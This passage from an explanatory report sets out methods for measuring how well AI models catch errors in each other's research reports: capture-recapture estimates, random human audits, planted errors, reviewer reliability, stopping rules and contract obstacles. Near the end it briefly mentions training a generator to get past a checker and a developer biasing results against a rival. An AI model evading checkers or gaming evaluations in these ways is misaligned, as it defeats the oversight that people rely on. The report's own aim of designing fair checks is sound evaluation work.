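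errors missed by both ≥ (found only by A × found only by B) / found by both = 30 × 20 / 30 = 20.

The checkers therefore found at most 80% of the errors, and may have found far fewer if they tend to miss the same ones. If their misses were as correlated as Claude's and GPT-5.4's in Song's experiment (0.31), A and B would have missed nearly 80 errors and found only about half of the total.

Chance also affects the counts. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) uses a version of Pólya's formula for small samples,

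(a + 1)(b + 1) / (c + 1) − 1,

together with a formula for its variance. For A and B, it gives a total of 99, with a 95% interval of about 84 to 115. So even if the checkers were truly independent, they could have missed anywhere from 4 to 35 errors.

The assumption can fail if the checkers specialise in different kinds of error. Suppose one finds 40 errors in numbers, the other finds 40 in citations, and only one error is on both lists. The formula then implies at least 39 × 39 / 1 = 1,521 missed errors, which is more than the number of claims. The remedy is to estimate each kind of error separately, because the assumption is more plausible within a single kind.

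An audit avoids the assumption. The organisers pick 200 of the 900 unflagged claims at random and have people check them. If they find six errors, the best estimate for all 900 is 6 × 900 / 200 = 27 missed errors. That brings the estimated total to 107, of which the checkers together found about 75%. A found 56% and B found 47%. The checkers' 20 false alarms are 2.2% of the 893 correct claims.

Because the audit found only six errors, the estimate has a wide range. An exact calculation gives a 95% range of about 12 to 54 missed errors, so the checkers found between 60% and 87%. Still, if the checkers had missed 80 errors, the audit should have found about 18, so finding only six is strong evidence that their misses were less correlated than in Song's experiment.

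The audit works whatever the models have in common, because people read a random sample of the unflagged claims. Every missed error has the same 200 in 900 chance of being in the sample, whether the models missed it because of shared training data, a bad source or chance. A panel of 20 models therefore needs no larger an audit than a panel of two. The calculation assumes that people recognise an error when they read it. It also covers only these 1,000 claims, and the next batch of reports could be easier or harder.

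The organisers can also work out whether to pay for another checker. Chang and Zhang prove that if all the checkers are interchangeable, an extra one will find on average at most this many new errors: the number found by exactly one existing checker, divided by the number of existing checkers. Here the limit is (30 + 20) / 2 = 25. It doesn't apply to a new kind of checker, such as software that compares numbers with the original data.

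A thousand claims would be too few to rank similar checkers. Checker A found 30 errors that Checker B missed, and B found 20 that A missed, but two equally good checkers would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. The pilot would need roughly 4,000 claims with the same error rate to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

### Planted errors as a second measure

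An audit of claims can miss omissions. If a report leaves out a study that contradicts its conclusion, the auditor has no claim to sample. The organisers can measure how often omissions are caught by deleting necessary information from some reports and checking whether anyone notices. Litvak's results suggest that many would go unnoticed. All seven errors that no system found were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of preregistration (the plan researchers publish before a study) and the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged either omission.

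Planted errors also give an exact count of what the checkers missed, which makes them a useful comparison with the audit. Bianchi and colleagues had people assess their checker's flags on 60 published papers, and those people confirmed 263 errors. The team also planted 90 errors, of which the checker found 60.0%. If it found real errors at the same rate, it missed about 175 in the published papers.

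That last step is uncertain because planted errors may be unusually easy or hard to find. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly all the errors. The score also depends on the mix of errors. A checker that finds 90% of wrong numbers and 30% of omissions will score 60% on a test with equal numbers of each, but only 42% on reports in which omissions make up 80% of the errors. Where the human audit can show how common each kind of error is, the organisers should weight the results for planted errors accordingly. They should also keep unaltered copies of the reports to measure false alarms, and never plant errors in a version that somebody might use.

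### How reliable the human answer key is

People have to decide what counts as an error, and a small change in that standard can affect the results more than the choice of checker does. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured this in *One note in three*, an audit of three commercial products that write clinical notes from consultations. AI reviewers first looked for possible errors, and two models then tried to refute them. When the researchers gave one of these two models lenient instructions instead of strict ones, with the same evidence, the share of possible errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Human reviewers could also differ if one counts only misleading statements and another counts every imprecision. The organisers should therefore write the standard, with examples, before anyone sees the results.

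A physician checked a sample from Fox and colleagues' audit without knowing the verdicts, and upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors. The sample also included nine possible errors that the models had rated important and then rejected, and the physician considered all nine genuine. Checking only the confirmed errors would have suggested that the answer key was reliable, so a pilot should have people recheck both confirmed and rejected flags.

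Human reviewers may miss errors too. In an evaluation that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. Some of that gap may come from different standards, but missed errors would distort an audit. If the auditors in the example recognise only 60% of the errors they read, the six they found imply ten in the sample and 45 among all the unflagged claims. The checkers' estimated detection rate then falls from 75% to 64%.

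The organisers can mix flagged, unflagged and planted claims in one queue without labelling them, and have two reviewers judge each claim separately. Each reviewer should record a first verdict, then see any argument from a checker and record a second. Comparing both verdicts with the answer key shows how often the argument helped reviewers find a real error and how often it misled them. If new evidence justifies correcting the answer key, the organisers should apply the correction to every arm of the pilot and keep the original key.

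A required human sign-off doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the work. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a system for literature reviews that stops for human approval at each stage. After briefly using it, 34.9% of participants said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking. The pilot should record how long reviewers spend on each claim and how many planted errors they approve.

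### Time, false alarms and stopping

At ten minutes per flag, investigating the 100 flags in the example takes about 17 hours, or 12.5 minutes for each confirmed error. The audit takes another 33 hours and finds only six errors. The audit is worth the time because it measures the detection rate. An organisation could run smaller audits once it knows roughly how well the checks work.

The price of the model alone can be misleading, as Litvak's figures show. GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning found 66 planted errors and made 704 comments, while Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 and made 227. Both cost 40 cents a paper or less. If each comment took ten minutes to investigate, GPT-5.5's 477 extra comments would take about 80 hours, for 14 more planted errors found. Some of the extra comments may have identified real flaws in the original papers, but Litvak did not assess this.

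The organisers should decide in advance what would end the pilot. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) recommends that software testers continue until the upper bound on the remaining risk is low enough, not just the estimate. Suppose an organisation will accept errors in at most 5% of unflagged claims. The audit of 200 gives an estimate of 3% with an upper limit of 6%, so the audit should continue. If the organisers check another 200 claims and find six more errors, the estimate stays at 3% and the upper limit falls to about 4.7%. They should decide beforehand how many times they will look at the results, and widen the intervals to allow for this, because somebody who keeps checking until the result looks good will sometimes stop on a lucky sample.

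The organisers should drop a checker if its false alarms take more time than its finds are worth, or if a self-check does equally well for less. They should suspend the whole pilot if confidential material leaks or people start publishing reports without the required checks. If reviewers fall behind, the organisers should reduce the number of reports rather than leave flags unread.

The organisers need to retest the checker whenever its model changes, but they may not know when that happens. Litvak points out that several model names refer to whatever version the provider is currently running, and that the commercial review tools gave no version number. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 lets the company update its service and requires it to notify customers only if an update materially reduces what the service can do. The organisers should therefore keep a secret set of test claims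 and run the checker on them at regular intervals, as well as after any announced change. If detection drops, the earlier results no longer apply to the current checker. Tests on news claims need new material each time, because a published fact-check can give the checker the answer.

### Obstacles between companies

Sending a report to a second developer's model means giving another company the contents, which may include unpublished results or patients' data. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a customer's inputs and outputs are confidential and Anthropic may not train on them. OpenAI commits in its agreement not to use them to improve its services unless the customer agrees. But the customer must have the right to send the material, and a journal that received a manuscript in confidence might not. A pilot could begin with public documents and reports written for the purpose.

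Contracts also limit what developers may do with each other's outputs. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its services to build a competing product or train a competing model. OpenAI's agreement forbids using outputs to develop competing models, as did its general terms in July 2026. A log of one model's mistakes, with another model's corrections, would be valuable training data for the first model's developer. Measuring the checks differs from training on them, but the companies would need to agree in writing on who may see the log and for what purpose. Keeping the log from the developers during the pilot would also prevent them from using it to train a generator to get past the checker.

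Such agreements are possible even between rivals in a dispute. In August 2025, Anthropic ended OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had violated its terms, but said it would preserve access for benchmarking and safety evaluation (Dataconomy, 2025). The two companies published their tests of each other's models later that month. Bowman and colleagues write that they exchanged results beforehand to avoid major misunderstandings. They also avoided precise comparisons, partly because Anthropic had more access to its own models and more experience with them. A pilot that compares detection rates needs precise comparisons, so it needs to give every checker equal access.

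Each developer would benefit from a result showing that its own model caught many errors in its rival's reports. It could make that result more likely by choosing topics on which the rival is weak, telling its checker to flag anything doubtful, or arguing for a strict definition of an error only when judging the rival's work. An independent organiser should therefore choose the topics, write one set of instructions for all the models and hire reviewers who don't know which company's model wrote or checked a claim. Reporting false alarms as prominently as detected errors would remove much of the incentive to flag too many claims.

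Evaluators' independence is hard to secure. In September 2026, executives of six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a document promising to work with independent outside evaluators. But according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), these evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest. An evaluator who needs a company's permission for the next test has a reason to go easy on the company in the current one. Before the first report goes out for checking, the organisers could reduce that pressure by paying for ordinary access to the models and securing the right to publish.
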